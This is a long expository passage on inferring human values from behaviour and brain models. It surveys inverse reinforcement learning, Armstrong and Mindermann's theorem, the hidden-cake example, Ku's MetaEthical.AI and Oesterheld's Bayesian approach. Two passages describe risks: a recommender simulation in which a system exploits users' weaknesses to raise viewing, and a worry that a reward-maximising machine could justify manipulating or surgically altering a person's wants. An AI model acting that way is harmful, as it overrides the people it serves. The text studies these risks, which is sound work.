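### Why prediction is not enough

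If someone will delay saving for a pension by thirty years, an assistant that only imitates them will delay it too. To do better, the assistant needs a model of which entries in the record of their behaviour are mistakes. Christiano calls this model "the main affair", because it determines which entries the assistant discards.

The elicitor can't use predictive accuracy to determine which model of mistakes is right. Two models can both predict every entry in the table, even if one classifies the thirty years as weakness of will and the other as a settled preference for spending money while young.

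Researchers often model mistakes as random noise, for example by assuming that people choose at random but are more likely to pick better actions. Christiano thinks this is good enough for driving from one place to another, where people are close to rational, but not for designing a city or running a company. He doubts that describing how people fall short of rationality would be any easier than describing their behaviour in full. Someone who seeks a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising will most likely arrive at "reproductive success", which is not what they were looking for.

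### When the person makes no mistakes

The problem is much easier if the person is rational, and two fields have worked on that case for decades. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both. Economists call it dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning. Both assume that the person acts to maximise the expected total of some reward function, with later rewards counting for less, and look for the reward function that would explain the behaviour.

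Knowing people's rewards helps predict what they will do when conditions change. Denmark has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that economists could not learn the effect of a lower tax from past data. They instead inferred drivers' preferences from the cars they owned and traded, then simulated other tax rates. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

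Even a rational person's behaviour does not determine a single reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result, which holds for people who choose with some randomness as well. Take any reward R(s, a, s′) for going from state s to state s′ by action a, give every state an arbitrary number Φ, and replace the reward with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

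where γ is the factor by which the person discounts each step into the future. The behaviour stays the same. Suppose someone walks from home through a park to a café, without discounting, and Φ is 50 for the park and 0 for everywhere else. The new function adds 50 when they enter the park and takes 50 away when they leave, so the total for the walk is what it was before.

According to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), the ambiguity arises because choices depend only on the differences between the values of the available actions. Adding the same amount to every value therefore doesn't change the choices. Researchers who need a single answer choose one by convention, such as fixing the reward of one action at zero.

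This ambiguity does not change how an elicitor ranks complete futures, as long as discounting makes the value of Φ at the far end fade. All the futures open to the person start from the same present, so Φ shifts the total for each of them by the same amount.

A different ambiguity can do harm when circumstances change. Imagine a shop that sells only closed boxes, half containing an apple and half a pear, and a customer who buys a box whenever it costs less than £5. Apples may be worth £10 to this customer and pears nothing, or the other way round. The difference doesn't affect which boxes they buy, but it matters once the shop sells fruit singly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that, for the standard models of behaviour, the ambiguity is harmless when the inferred rewards are used in the environment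 where they were learned, but the rewards are not guaranteed to carry over to a new one.

In the thought experiment, the lookup table already lists what the customer would do in the new shop. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that one can answer such questions by watching a rational person in enough different environments. An elicitor with a less complete record could use the method from Lazzati and Metelli's *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), which is to keep every reward function that fits the evidence and choose whatever does best under the least favourable one.

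### The hidden cake

Inferring values from behaviour becomes difficult when the person might be making mistakes. Suppose someone counts anything delayed at half its value. Eating a slice of cake is worth 4 to them at the time, and the stomach ache that follows later is worth −6. With the cake in front of them, they value eating it at 4 − 3 = +1, so they eat it. The day before, the pleasure and the pain were both in the future, so they valued eating it at 2 − 3 = −1 and asked a friend to hide the cake.

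At least two explanations fit this behaviour. Most people would conclude that this person does not want the cake on balance, since 4 − 6 = −2, and that they give too much weight to the present. The person could also be perfectly rational and discount nothing, but have odd tastes. Suppose having a friend hide a cake is worth 3 to them, and eating a cake that nobody hid is worth 1, stomach ache included. The day before, they can ask the friend to hide the cake and get 3, or not ask and end up with 1, so they ask. If the cake is on the table, they can eat it and get 1 or leave it and get 0, so they eat it.

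At least two more readings fit both acts:

| Reading | Friend hides the cake | Person eats the cake | Person leaves the cake on the table | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased towards the present | 0 | −2 | 0 | Halves everything delayed |
| Rational, with odd tastes | 3 | 1 | 0 | Picks the best |
| Anti-rational | −3 | −1 | 0 | Picks the worst |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | Does the same whatever the values are |

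Whether a friend should take the cake away depends on which reading is right. Taking it away helps the biased person and the anti-rational one, deprives the rational one of something they want, and makes no difference to the indifferent one. The friend might also suspect that the craving is genuine and the planning is at fault, because the person worries too much about stomach aches that are still a day away.

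More evidence of the same sort doesn't show which interpretation is right. If the person also puts their alarm clock out of reach and locks their phone in a drawer, someone who interprets them as rational can assume they also like distant clocks and locked drawers.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a similar example, set at a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, and the person divides a reward *t* steps away by 1 + *t*. At the door, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they join. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

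Skalse and Abate prove that when people discount in this way, their behaviour generally contains too little information to identify the best policy, even if the elicitor models the discounting correctly. It is also unclear what "best" would mean, since the gym member changes their mind about exercising between the door and the inside. Exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward's value by the same factor for each step of delay, is the only kind that never causes such reversals. The gym member's rewards and way of discounting are fixed, so in one sense their preferences never change, yet they still reverse their choice between the same two futures.

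### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the cake example is an instance of a general problem. They write π for the person's policy, R for the reward function and *p* for the planner, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner describes how the person turns wants into actions, including any mistakes. A pair (*p*, R) explains the person's behaviour if *p*(R) = π.

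Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, there is a planner that produces π from that reward function. The proof uses the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. No possible behaviour therefore rules out any reward function.

A very small case shows how little behaviour can reveal about values. Suppose a person either likes or dislikes cake, and either eats it or refuses it. A planner is a rule that assigns an action to each taste. There are four possible planners, of which one is rational, one is anti-rational, one always eats and one always refuses. Combining them with the two tastes gives eight pairs. If the person eats the cake, four pairs remain, two with a liking for cake and two with a dislike, so the observation rules out half of the explanations without showing which taste the person has.

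A helper cannot protect the person by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the harm as regret, the gap between what the person could have had and what the helper's policy gets them. Drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, they show that for any policy the helper adopts, some reward function makes the regret at least half the maximum possible. In a single choice between two actions with rewards between −1 and 1, a helper who picks the wrong action may get −1 where the other would have given 1, a regret of 2. The best the helper can do is toss a coin, which gives 0 on average and a regret of 1.

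Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The policy describes what the person does, while the reward function represents what would be good by that person's own standards.

### Simplicity does not pick out the right pair

More than one theory always fits the data, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones. The planner that ignores its input seems too contrived to survive a preference for simplicity.

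To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then describe three explanations that no one would accept but that are about as short as any explanation can be. They call these pairs degenerate:

- The indifferent planner always returns π, and the reward function is zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.
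- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.

The proof compares each pair with the policy itself. Write K for the length of the shortest program. Anyone who has a pair that fits can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes only a short extra program. So for some small number *c*, every pair that fits satisfies

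K(*p*, R) ≥ K(π) − *c*

Conversely, a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, so each pair has complexity at most K(π) + *c*. Each is therefore within 2*c* of the simplest explanation. If the policy took a billion bits to describe and *c* were a few hundred, the difference would be negligible.

A shorter argument shows that we can't even use simplicity to tell the person's values from their exact opposite. Let −*p* be the planner that reverses the sign of its input and then does what *p* would do. Then −*p* applied to −R gives *p*(R), which is π. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program, so "the person pursues what they want" and "the person pursues the opposite of what they want" are explanations of nearly equal length.

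These proofs depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right pair has the code "0" and every other pair has an enormously long code, so that the simplest pair would be the right one, but only someone who already knew the right pair could do this. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum take little code, but there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

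They also conjecture that the right pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, partly because a good account of someone's mistakes has to contain a lot of numbers. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods. An adequate planner would have to include how strong this effect is for each person and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of irrationality also vary. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour differently, and some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. Settling these questions adds information that was not in the policy.

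Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the degenerate pairs near the minimum. So does counting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function, because each degenerate pair has one part that is trivially simple. Requiring both parts to be equally complex would exclude the three examples, but a pair that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy planner in all others could still meet the requirement, because its complexity is spread over both parts.

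A reader of Christiano's post proposed an unlimited search through every model that contains a goal, a picture of the world and a rule for acting. With complete data, the reader argued, the starting assumptions would hardly matter. Christiano replied that the search would find an excellent predictor of the person, but nothing would ensure that the part labelled "utility function" contained the person's values. When the reader wrote out the equations, the picture of the world and the reward function were multiplied together, so the search could attribute to one what belonged to the other. The reader agreed that the proposal needed more structure, and suggested fitting the picture of the world first, using situations in which the person only watches.

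### Premises that behaviour cannot supply

The elicitor needs a normative assumption, a premise about what counts as a value and what counts as a mistake. For the cake, it might be that plans made in advance are better evidence of what people want than acts under temptation. That favours the first reading in the table. The opposite premise, that people find out what they want only when it is in front of them, favours the conclusion that the person wants to eat the cake.

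Asking the person which premise is right gives the elicitor no new information, because the lookup table already records that they would say "I wish I hadn't eaten that". An elicitor who assumes a rational planner can explain the remark as politeness or a desire for sympathy. To treat it as evidence of a mistake, the elicitor has to assume that people's regrets are sincere and are authoritative about what they value.

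People nevertheless judge each other's wants and lapses all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem also applies to human observers, so people who agree must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope a small set of such assumptions would be enough and that the rest could be learned from data.

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) describes several kinds of assumptions for inferring values from behaviour. Some come from people's ordinary understanding of one another, for example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not enjoying it. These seem so obvious that programmers may build them in without noticing, such as when they correct "obvious errors" in their data. Others are meta-preferences, such as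 wanting moral values to outweigh tastes when the two conflict, or wanting to be free of unconscious prejudice. Still others are rules for extending preferences to situations nobody has met before. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be far too complex to write by hand.

Another proposal starts with a planner that is rational apart from random noise and adjusts it until it fits the behaviour of someone with systematic biases. Armstrong and Mindermann call this promising. It also makes the normative assumption that the right planner is somewhere near the rational one, which rules out the anti-rational and indifferent readings of the cake example. It does not rule out the reading in which the person is rational and has odd tastes, which requires no adjustment to the planner.

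### When the account of mistakes is slightly wrong

If the elicitor has chosen good assumptions and a nearly right planner, one would hope that the inferred values are nearly right too.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that inferring a reward function from behaviour can fail badly when the assumed discount factor is wrong. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the functions rank all policies in the same order. For the standard planners, an error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward function about 0.5 away from the true one, which means the two are close to unrelated.

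A small error in the assumed discount rate can cause a large error in the inferred preferences when large values nearly cancel. Say the person values £1 next year at 90p today. A bond that costs £900 and pays £1,000 in a year is worth exactly £900 to them, so they are indifferent to buying it. An elicitor who assumes 91p calculates that the bond is worth £10 more than it costs, and explains the person's indifference by a £10 dislike of bonds. If the person's real preferences in the matter are worth only a pound or two, the invented dislike outweighs them.

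Errors about the environment can be just as damaging. With exact foresight, the elicitor knows what will follow from each action. But the planner must also include what the person expected to follow, and the elicitor can still be wrong about that.

A slightly inaccurate account of the behaviour causes a similar problem. Suppose someone chooses between tea and coffee with some randomness and picks tea 50.1% of the time, which implies a faint preference for tea. If a small unmodelled habit accounts for 0.2 percentage points of that, the person actually prefers coffee. Skalse and Abate prove that errors of this sort are possible for every planner in which small changes to the rewards cause only small changes in behaviour. Their measure of error ignores how much is at stake, so it counts reversing a very faint set of preferences as a complete failure.

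*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) had already shown that the elicitor can safely misjudge how random the person's choices are. A wrong guess multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number, so their order doesn't change.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also find that small biases designed to do damage can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards, but that under certain conditions the error in the rewards is at most proportional to the error in the planner, so better psychology would steadily improve estimates of what people want. Skalse and Abate object that these results assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases, and that one of the other conditions is hard to interpret. They also mention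 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong planner led to large errors that shrank as the planner improved. The theorems prove that disastrous errors are possible, though the experiments suggest they are not inevitable. Neither shows how large the error is for a particular person, because checking that would require knowing the person's values.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on human error also simplifies by assuming that the person's policy stays fixed while the elicitor watches. Someone who is still learning a task acts differently from one week to the next. The lookup table avoids this problem because it lists what the person would do after every sequence of observations, including those that teach them something.

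### Knowing someone's weaknesses but not their wants

Gorman and Armstrong argue that it is dangerous to model a person's mistakes first and deduce their values afterwards, even if the model of mistakes is the main part of the problem. They built a simulation to illustrate why.

In the simulation, a system recommends one video a day to a user, chosen from 1,000, and its goal is for the user to watch to the end. Each video has five features that relate to the user's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Let Δ_R be the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. The probability that the user watches to the end is

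e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

so a good story and a well-aimed trick work equally well. Only the story does the user any good. Watching is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to them, compared with 0 for doing something else, so a video has to match their preferences fairly closely to be worth the time.

Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 simulated users. A system given both the users' preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of the videos and left them at about −2.4, worse off than if they had done something else. A system that chose the video each user would like best got users to watch only 46% of the videos but left them at about +3. Among the systems that optimised for views and started with partial information, the one given only the preferences did the least harm. The one given only the weaknesses began by exploiting them as much as it could, and became less harmful as it learned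 what users liked.

Some of this follows from the set-up, because tricks have no value to the user by definition and three of the four systems that chase views have to learn what they lack by trial and error. All of those systems end up near −2.4 once they have learned enough, so if the goal is wrong, knowing someone's preferences first only delays the harm. The order of learning matters most for an elicitor that is still working out the person's values but can already act on what it knows.

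Armstrong and Mindermann raise a related worry about manipulation. A complete policy includes what the person would do after propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. If the elicitor treats the person as rational throughout, whatever they pursue after the surgery counts as something they want. A machine that maximises the person's reward function could then increase the reward by replacing hard-to-satisfy wants with easier ones. Even if the machine assigns a low probability to the new wants being genuine, the possible reward may be large enough to justify the surgery.

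One definition of overriding someone's reward function is putting them in a situation where their own policy serves that function badly. This matches the ordinary idea of manipulation, but it works only if the elicitor already has the right pair of reward function and planner, the process that turns the reward function into behaviour. It also has the awkward implication that failing to make an irrational person perfectly rational counts as overriding them.

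### Are there real values to find?

Christiano says the whole approach rests on an optimistic assumption, that a human is an imperfect rational agent with real values that someone could extract. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of agents, objected that any coherent view of the world needs this assumption. Kosoy asked what it means to call a person's choices right or wrong if there are no real values that the person is imperfectly pursuing.

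In the same comment, which answered another reader's doubts about inferring values from behaviour, Kosoy imagined that people had discovered an intelligent alien species with its own values and biases. If the aliens cooperated and thousands of brilliant people studied them for generations, the researchers would surely come to understand what the aliens valued. Their work would be much like that of physicists discovering the laws of nature, and there is a mathematical account of how to discover those laws with unlimited computing. Kosoy therefore expected that someone could write a similar account of discovering values.

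Christiano did not see how the comparison with physics helped, because the easy goal inference problem already assumes unlimited powers of inference. The difficulty is to say what the elicitor should infer. He also listed some ways in which a person might not be pursuing fixed preferences. A person might consist of interacting processes that want different things. Their preferences might change over time or depend on which options are available. They might also have conflicting preferences about their own preferences, and resolve the conflicts differently depending on the order in which they think things through. He saw no reason why decisions could not be right or wrong for such people.

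The thought experiment rules out preferences that change over time, but the other three possibilities remain. Kosoy had an answer to the first. If several agents with different utility functions reach an efficient compromise, where none could do better without another doing worse, the group acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of their utilities. An elicitor could look for that sum. Christiano replied that real committees have rarely reached an efficient compromise, so the elicitor would have to work out what they would agree on if they kept deliberating. Kosoy thought that a good enough method would infer this eventual agreement from their behaviour by treating errors as the result of limited thinking power.

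Kosoy and Christiano disagreed less than this suggests. Kosoy claimed only that a utility function is the right standard for judging people's choices, not that it describes how they behave. When people notice a bias in themselves, they tend to think "it was stupid of me to do that" rather than "I don't know what I want". Christiano accepted that people would be happy to see some utility functions maximised, and that observing people is the way to find one. But he doubted that solving an inverse problem on their behaviour would be enough.

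Kosoy seems right that people's choices can be mistakes only by some standard, but that standard need not rank every future. Someone who wants to stay dry but leaves their umbrella at home has made a mistake, even if they have no preference between life as a surgeon and life as a cellist. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not settle whether people have a complete ranking. It shows that behaviour and simplicity are not enough to identify the true pair of planner and reward function, but it allows that there is one.

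Kosoy also argued that if values could not be inferred from behaviour, they would have to exist outside the physical universe. But the workings of a person's brain are physical too, and two brains can work differently yet produce the same lookup table. The difference between wanting the cake and failing to resist it may lie in those workings.

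## Reading values from a complete physical model of the person

In a forum debate about human values, one participant asked what anyone would do with the workings of a brain if they had them. Suppose we had a data file with the state and connections of every neuron, and a simulator that predicts exactly how the brain will respond to any input. How would we turn these into a utility function? The simulator by itself gives the lookup table of the person's behaviour. The data file also shows how the person arrives at each action, but it doesn't identify which part of that process constitutes wanting something.

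The other side of the debate answered that a mathematical definition of the person's utility function would be enough, because a machine could estimate whatever followed from it. The questioner wanted a procedure that turns the data file into numbers. With unlimited computing power this disagreement mostly disappears, since any definition that a computer can evaluate is also a procedure. But the definition has to refer to things in the file, which "whatever this person wants" does not do.

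### From neurons to beliefs and desires

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is an attempt to write such a definition as a program. It starts from a complete causal model, in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's sense, of the world and the brains in it. Such a model specifies how each variable depends on its causes, so it covers interventions as well as observations. For example, a recording might show that one neuron always fires just before another, but the causal model also determines whether the second would still fire if a surgeon silenced the first.

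The program then looks for the decision algorithm that the brain carries out. A decision algorithm describes the person in terms of degrees of belief and preferences, and *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* requires a translation from brain states into its terms. Suppose a certain brain state translates as "believes it is raining and wants to stay dry". The elicitor can let the brain run for a moment and translate the result, or translate first and let the algorithm run. Both routes have to end in the same decision, such as taking an umbrella, and they have to agree for every possible state of the brain. If *T* is the brain's next step, *D* the algorithm's next step and *f* the translation, the condition for a brain state *b* is roughly

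*f*(*T*(*b*)) = *D*(*f*(*b*))

This condition can rule out explanations that fit the behaviour perfectly. Two pupils might give the same answers to every multiplication question, one by calculating and the other from memory. An algorithm that carries digits from column to column describes the first pupil but not the second, because nothing in the second pupil's brain corresponds to a carried digit.

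Many algorithms could still pass, so Ku adds further criteria. The algorithm should compress the brain's causal rule, which means giving a short description that accounts for much of what the brain does. Its degrees of belief should be consistent with the laws of probability, and its decisions should serve its goals. It should also explain as much of the brain as possible, so an algorithm that describes one reflex perfectly and nothing else scores badly.

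The causal model supplies the facts about the brain, but not these criteria. The requirement that decisions serve goals is a version of the philosophical principle of charity, which is to interpret people as mostly sensible. Using compression as a criterion is also a choice. One critic pointed out that someone with perfect knowledge of the brain could predict everything from physics without mentioning beliefs or wants, and asked for whom the psychological description is supposed to be a better explanation. The critic wanted the machine to model people by their own standards for attributing thoughts. Ku holds that physical states really are beliefs and desires if they play the right role, and uses the criteria to define that role. The elicitor already has perfect predictions, so it needs a reason other than prediction to look for beliefs and desires.

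### What the thoughts are about

The elicitor can't use the fact that the person prefers X to Y without knowing what X and Y are. Ku starts with sensations, which refer only to their own occurrence. More complicated thoughts are logical and causal combinations of these, such as "the cause of this sensation and that one". Someone who reaches for a cup in the dark is reasoning about the cause of what they saw earlier. If attributing a thought about that cause explains the brain better than attributing thoughts about sensations alone, the person is thinking about the cup.

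Ku gives each thought a rule that determines what it refers to in any possible world. Listing the things a thought applies to isn't enough to define it, because "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to exactly the same animals but still mean different things. Applying the rules to the actual world turns a preference between thoughts into a preference between outcomes.

The same critic objected that what someone wants also depends on what their brain is connected to. A thermostat's metal strip bends with the temperature and flips a switch. If the switch controls a heater, the thermostat warms a cold room, but the same switch could control an air conditioner. Likewise, if the first human an observer saw was a hunter-gatherer, the observer might conclude that people value nutritious food and healthy children. If that first human instead had an electrode stimulating their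 pleasure centres, the observer might conclude that people value pleasant brain states, although the two brains are basically the same.

Ku replies that very simple systems refer only to their own sensory states, whereas people refer to outside things by reasoning about causes. The elicitor can also trace the wires, because the causal model includes the world. This answers the thermostat example better than the example of the two humans, because even a complete model doesn't determine which surroundings best reveal what a brain is for.

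Ku concedes that the first version takes the world's ontology as given, perhaps by an oracle or by a model the machine has already inferred. That leaves out a substantial part of the work, since a list of particles doesn't show which of them make up a cup or a friend.

### The person's own standards

The best-matching algorithm describes what the person wants now, including anything they want because of a habit they would like to lose. Ku is looking for what the person would value if they made better decisions, by their own standards, about what to value. Suppose a father notices that he favours his elder child and believes that he should love his children equally. Ku counts it as an improvement if this belief leads him to care more about the younger one, but as a distortion if a blow to the head has the same effect.

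Ku first tried to extract such standards from the brain and apply them directly, but came to think the brain is too messy for this. The program instead simulates every possible continuation of the person and finds the utility function of each. It gives a continuation more weight if its choices about what to value satisfy the person's standards, if it is still recognisably the same agent, and if it is likely to happen. Ku included sameness because some continuations drift so far that they would reveal the values of "a stranger or a funhouse mirror distortion". The program then combines all the utility functions into one ranking.

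So the elicitor has to weigh competing preferences even with only one person, because that person has many possible continuations. Assuming that the person's preferences never change doesn't prevent this, since the continuations are hypothetical and can change their minds.

A reader asked how the program could distinguish distortions from genuine values, given that one person's bias may be another person's taste. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher standards. Ku expects noise and bias to be examples of distortion, but the definition doesn't mention them. The same reader worried that removing distortions would remove what makes people different. Ku doesn't believe in standards that apply to all agents, and expects people's standards to overlap without being identical.

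This answer is attractive because the person supplies the premise about what counts as a mistake. But the elicitor first has to find the person's standards in their brain. The father's thought that he should love his children equally might be a standard he holds, or it might only be a memory of something his mother used to say. The elicitor has to use the matching criteria to decide which it is before weighting any continuation.

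Another reader pointed out that the final ranking orders outcomes but doesn't show how to choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed that the utility functions would have to cover lotteries as well. Lotteries matter only when foresight is imperfect. The reader also objected that the compromise, like Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences, depends on how finely the ontology divides outcomes. This objection applies even without uncertainty.

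Suppose one continuation prefers the sea to the town and another prefers the town to the sea, so they disagree about one pair of outcomes. If the ontology splits the town into two versions, and each continuation is indifferent between them, the continuations disagree about two pairs. A method that looks for the ranking with the fewest disagreements would then give this dispute twice as much weight.

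### Scoring goals with Bayes' theorem

Oesterheld treats the person as a physical object and asks what goal would best explain why someone might have chosen that object. He does not try to find beliefs and desires inside the brain.

In his toy universe of cells, a structure is a pattern on some finite set of cells at a particular time. It might be a person, a stone or half a stone, since nothing in such a world carries the label "agent". For a structure *s* and a utility function *u*, Bayes' theorem gives

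P(*u* | *s*) = P(*s* | *u*) × P(*u*) / P(*s*)

Here P(*u*) is how plausible the goal *u* is before anyone looks at the structure. P(*s* | *u*) is the probability that an approximately rational agent who wanted to maximise *u* would have chosen this structure. P(*s*) is the sum of P(*s* | *u*) × P(*u*) over all goals, which makes the final probabilities add up to 1.

Take a row of black and white cells, and a pattern of three cells that crawls along the row and turns the others black. There are eight possible patterns of three cells. Suppose there are only three candidate goals, with these made-up numbers:

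| Goal | P(*u*) | P(*s* \| *u*) | Product | P(*u* \| *s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many black cells as possible | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.649 |
| As many white cells as possible | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.026 |
| Indifferent to everything | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.325 |

An indifferent agent would choose each of the eight patterns equally often, so its entry is 0.125. The pattern is good at blackening cells, so that goal is the most probable. If the rules of the world turned every cell black regardless of the pattern, all three goals would have 0.125 in that column and the final probabilities would equal the starting ones. Oesterheld makes this point with entropy, or disorder, which increases almost everywhere. We don't usually suppose that an object wants more entropy just because entropy increases around it.

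The welfare of the structure in a history *h* of the world is the average over all the goals, weighted by their probabilities:

U(*h*) = Σ P(*u* | *s*) × *u*(*h*)

Let the first goal's utility be the share of cells that end up black, the second's the share that end up white, and the third's always 0. A history that ends with 80% black cells then has a welfare of 0.649 × 0.8 + 0.026 × 0.2, or about 0.52, and one that ends with 30% black cells has a welfare of about 0.21. Oesterheld doesn't think this average estimates a true utility function of the structure, because there is nothing to find beyond the structure itself.

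The method assigns a number to every history, but those numbers depend heavily on the probabilities used as inputs. Oesterheld calls the starting probabilities ultimately subjective. The assumption of approximate rationality excludes the reading on which the crawling pattern hates black cells and is very bad at avoiding them. Making that assumption precise requires a definition of rational choice, and philosophers still disagree about whether an agent should consider only what an action causes or also what the action is evidence for.

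Oesterheld also treats a structure's own goal as if it were the goal of someone who chose the structure. This is awkward for a person because, if anything chose human bodies, it was natural selection. Reproduction might be a better explanation than anything the person cares about for a body that digests food, fights infection and raises children. Christiano expected a principled search for the brain's goal to arrive at reproduction too.

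The method also makes little use of how a brain works. A structure gets a high score for a goal if it is good at bringing that goal about. The two pupils who give identical answers have identical effects on the world outside their heads, so they score the same for every goal that concerns that world.

Oesterheld suggests setting the starting probabilities with Solomonoff's measure of simplicity, in which each extra bit of description halves a goal's probability. He expects this to penalise goals tailored to the structure in question, but the penalty can be small. Suppose the structure is one of 1,024 patterns that blacken the row equally well, and the goal of blackening takes 5 bits to describe. That goal has a starting probability of 1/32 and would lead an agent to choose this pattern one time in 1,024, so multiplying the two probabilities gives 1/32,768.

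Another possible goal is that this exact pattern should exist. An agent with that goal would be certain to choose the pattern, so only the length of the description counts against it. One can describe the pattern by its place in the list of the 1,024 patterns that best blacken the row, using 5 bits to specify the list and 10 to specify the place. The product is again 1/32,768, apart from a few bits for stating that the pattern should exist. Those few bits don't grow with the complexity of the pattern, so a person's real goals would have only a limited advantage over the goal of being exactly as they are.

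### Three systems that value things

The brain may already separate values from errors, in which case the elicitor only has to find the right part. One forum writer suggested this after reading a 2011 chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, which describes three systems that each assign values to options before the brain makes a choice.

The model-based system predicts an action's result and evaluates how good it would be. The model-free system stores how well an action has turned out in the past. If a rat has learned to press a lever for cheese and someone then poisons the cheese, the model-free system continues to favour the lever, because it records the value of pressing and not the reason for it. The Pavlovian system makes animals approach things like food and withdraw from danger. In an experiment Hershberger reported in 1986, food moved away when animals approached it and came closer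 when they retreated, yet they could not help approaching.

If the three systems disagree, a person's choices may fit no utility function even though one of the systems has one. The writer thought that people might, on reflection, identify with the model-based system and dismiss the other two as shortcuts that evolved because planning takes so much computation. An elicitor with a complete model of the brain could then read the utility function from the model-based system. Yudkowsky was suspicious. He said that keeping only the system with a coherent utility function sounded right and would make things much easier, but that someone would then point out that love and friendship had been in the other two.

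The evidence for the three systems came largely from behaviour. A reader found psychological experiments in the chapter, and some standard results about brain cells that signal prediction errors, and asked whether brain studies alone showed three separate systems. The writer replied that some did, but admitted that nobody yet knew how the systems interact or whether the model-based one uses anything like a coherent utility function.

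Even if it does, the elicitor would need a reason to trust it by itself. Another reader argued that natural selection could act only on the combined output of all three systems. Planning might greatly overvalue something because an instinct always held it back, and its values would then be wrong without the instinct. Another worry was that people get much of their enjoyment from the other two systems, so they might want a world built to the planner's specification but not enjoy it.

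A later commenter questioned whether the systems are cleanly separate, noting that a plan often includes a step that the person doesn't understand and repeats because it worked last time, which mixes planning with stored values. Glimcher (2022) attributes structured inconsistencies in choice to context effects, in which the other options on offer change the person's preferences. In his example, someone prefers a sure $3 to a 50% chance of $10 when a 50% chance of $3 is also on offer, but prefers the chance of $10 once the third option is gone. A utility function that gives each option a fixed number can't reproduce this reversal, so isolating the model-based system won't produce a utility function if that system is subject to context effects too.

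### Labels for the parts of a brain

In *Learning human preferences*, Stuart Armstrong considers what the elicitor gains by looking inside the brain, and distinguishes three levels of knowledge. Black-box knowledge is a lookup table of the person's behaviour. White-box knowledge is the algorithm that produces the behaviour. Structured white-box knowledge also includes correct labels for the parts of the algorithm, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

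Armstrong argues that simplicity is a good guide for inferring an algorithm from behaviour, but not for labelling the algorithm's parts. In a diagram of the algorithm, observations might feed into two modules, "beliefs" and "preferences", which both feed into a third that chooses actions. Someone could swap the first two labels without changing any connections. They could also reduce those two modules to bare wires and call the rest of the brain the action selector. This last labelling is simpler than a sensible one because it doesn't need to specify where the modules begin and end. It is nearly the same as the indifferent planner, which produces the person's behaviour whatever their preferences are.

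The hidden cake example shows how far knowing the workings of a brain can help. Suppose the elicitor finds that the person's brain stores 4 for eating the cake and −6 for the stomach ache, halves the value of anything delayed, adds the results and acts if the total is positive. The person's behaviour also fits a rational person who values a hidden cake at 3 and eating one at 1. This brain stores neither of those values, so the elicitor can reject that explanation, which could not be ruled out from behaviour alone.

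But the elicitor can still interpret the halving in at least two ways, both consistent with what every neuron does. It may be a bias that makes the person neglect a pain they care about, in which case eating the cake is worth 4 − 6 = −2 to them. Or the −6 may be a forecast of how much the stomach ache will hurt and the −3 how much the person minds it, in which case eating the cake is worth 4 − 3 = +1 to them when the cake is on the table.

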